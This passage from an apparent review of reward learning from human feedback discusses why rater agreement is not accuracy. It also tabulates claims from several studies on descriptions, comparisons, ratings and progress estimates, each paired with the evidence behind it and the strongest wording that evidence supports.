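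Agreement between raters also doesn't measure accuracy. A generous rater and a strict one disagree on every score but may rank the demonstrations identically, in which case a learner could correct for the difference. Raters may also agree that a robot has finished 80% of a task, but that estimate doesn't show whether the robot acted safely. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* itself describes the two signals as carrying different information. The lower variation in progress estimates makes them worth testing, by training policies on each signal and comparing the returns.

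### The claims and the wording they support

| Claim | Measure | Noise scale | Runs | Interval on the difference | Strongest wording supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions are the most robust type (Metz and colleagues) | Return, and correlation with the true reward | Share of a range that differs between types | 3 per noise level in each of 6 environments | None reported | "In our three runs per noise level, noise heavily affected descriptions in only one of six simulated tasks." |
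| Comparisons become more informative than demonstrations at low β (Ghosal and colleagues) | Expected information from the best single query | Same β for both types | Calculated from the model, with sampled demonstrations | None reported | "In these grid worlds, a well-chosen comparison is more informative than a demonstration if both have the same low β." |
| Comparisons leave the least ambiguity (Larian and colleagues) | Volume of the rewards that fit all answers | None, because all answers are correct | None needed for the proof | Not applicable | "With a linear reward and unlimited correct answers, comparisons leave less ambiguity if they add an ordering that the other type doesn't imply." |
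| Ratings and choices often disagree (Bansal and colleagues) | Share of pairs with inconsistent answers | Natural human variation, with no known reward | 500 pairs | 54% to 62% disagreement, not a difference in noise tolerance | "People's ratings and choices disagreed on more than half of these pairs, counting ties." |
| People judge progress more consistently than quality (*How Much Progress Did I Make?*) | Standard deviation between people | Natural human variation | 4 kinds of imperfect demonstration | p-values from below 0.001 to 0.060 | "People agreed more about progress than about quality when the robot failed." |
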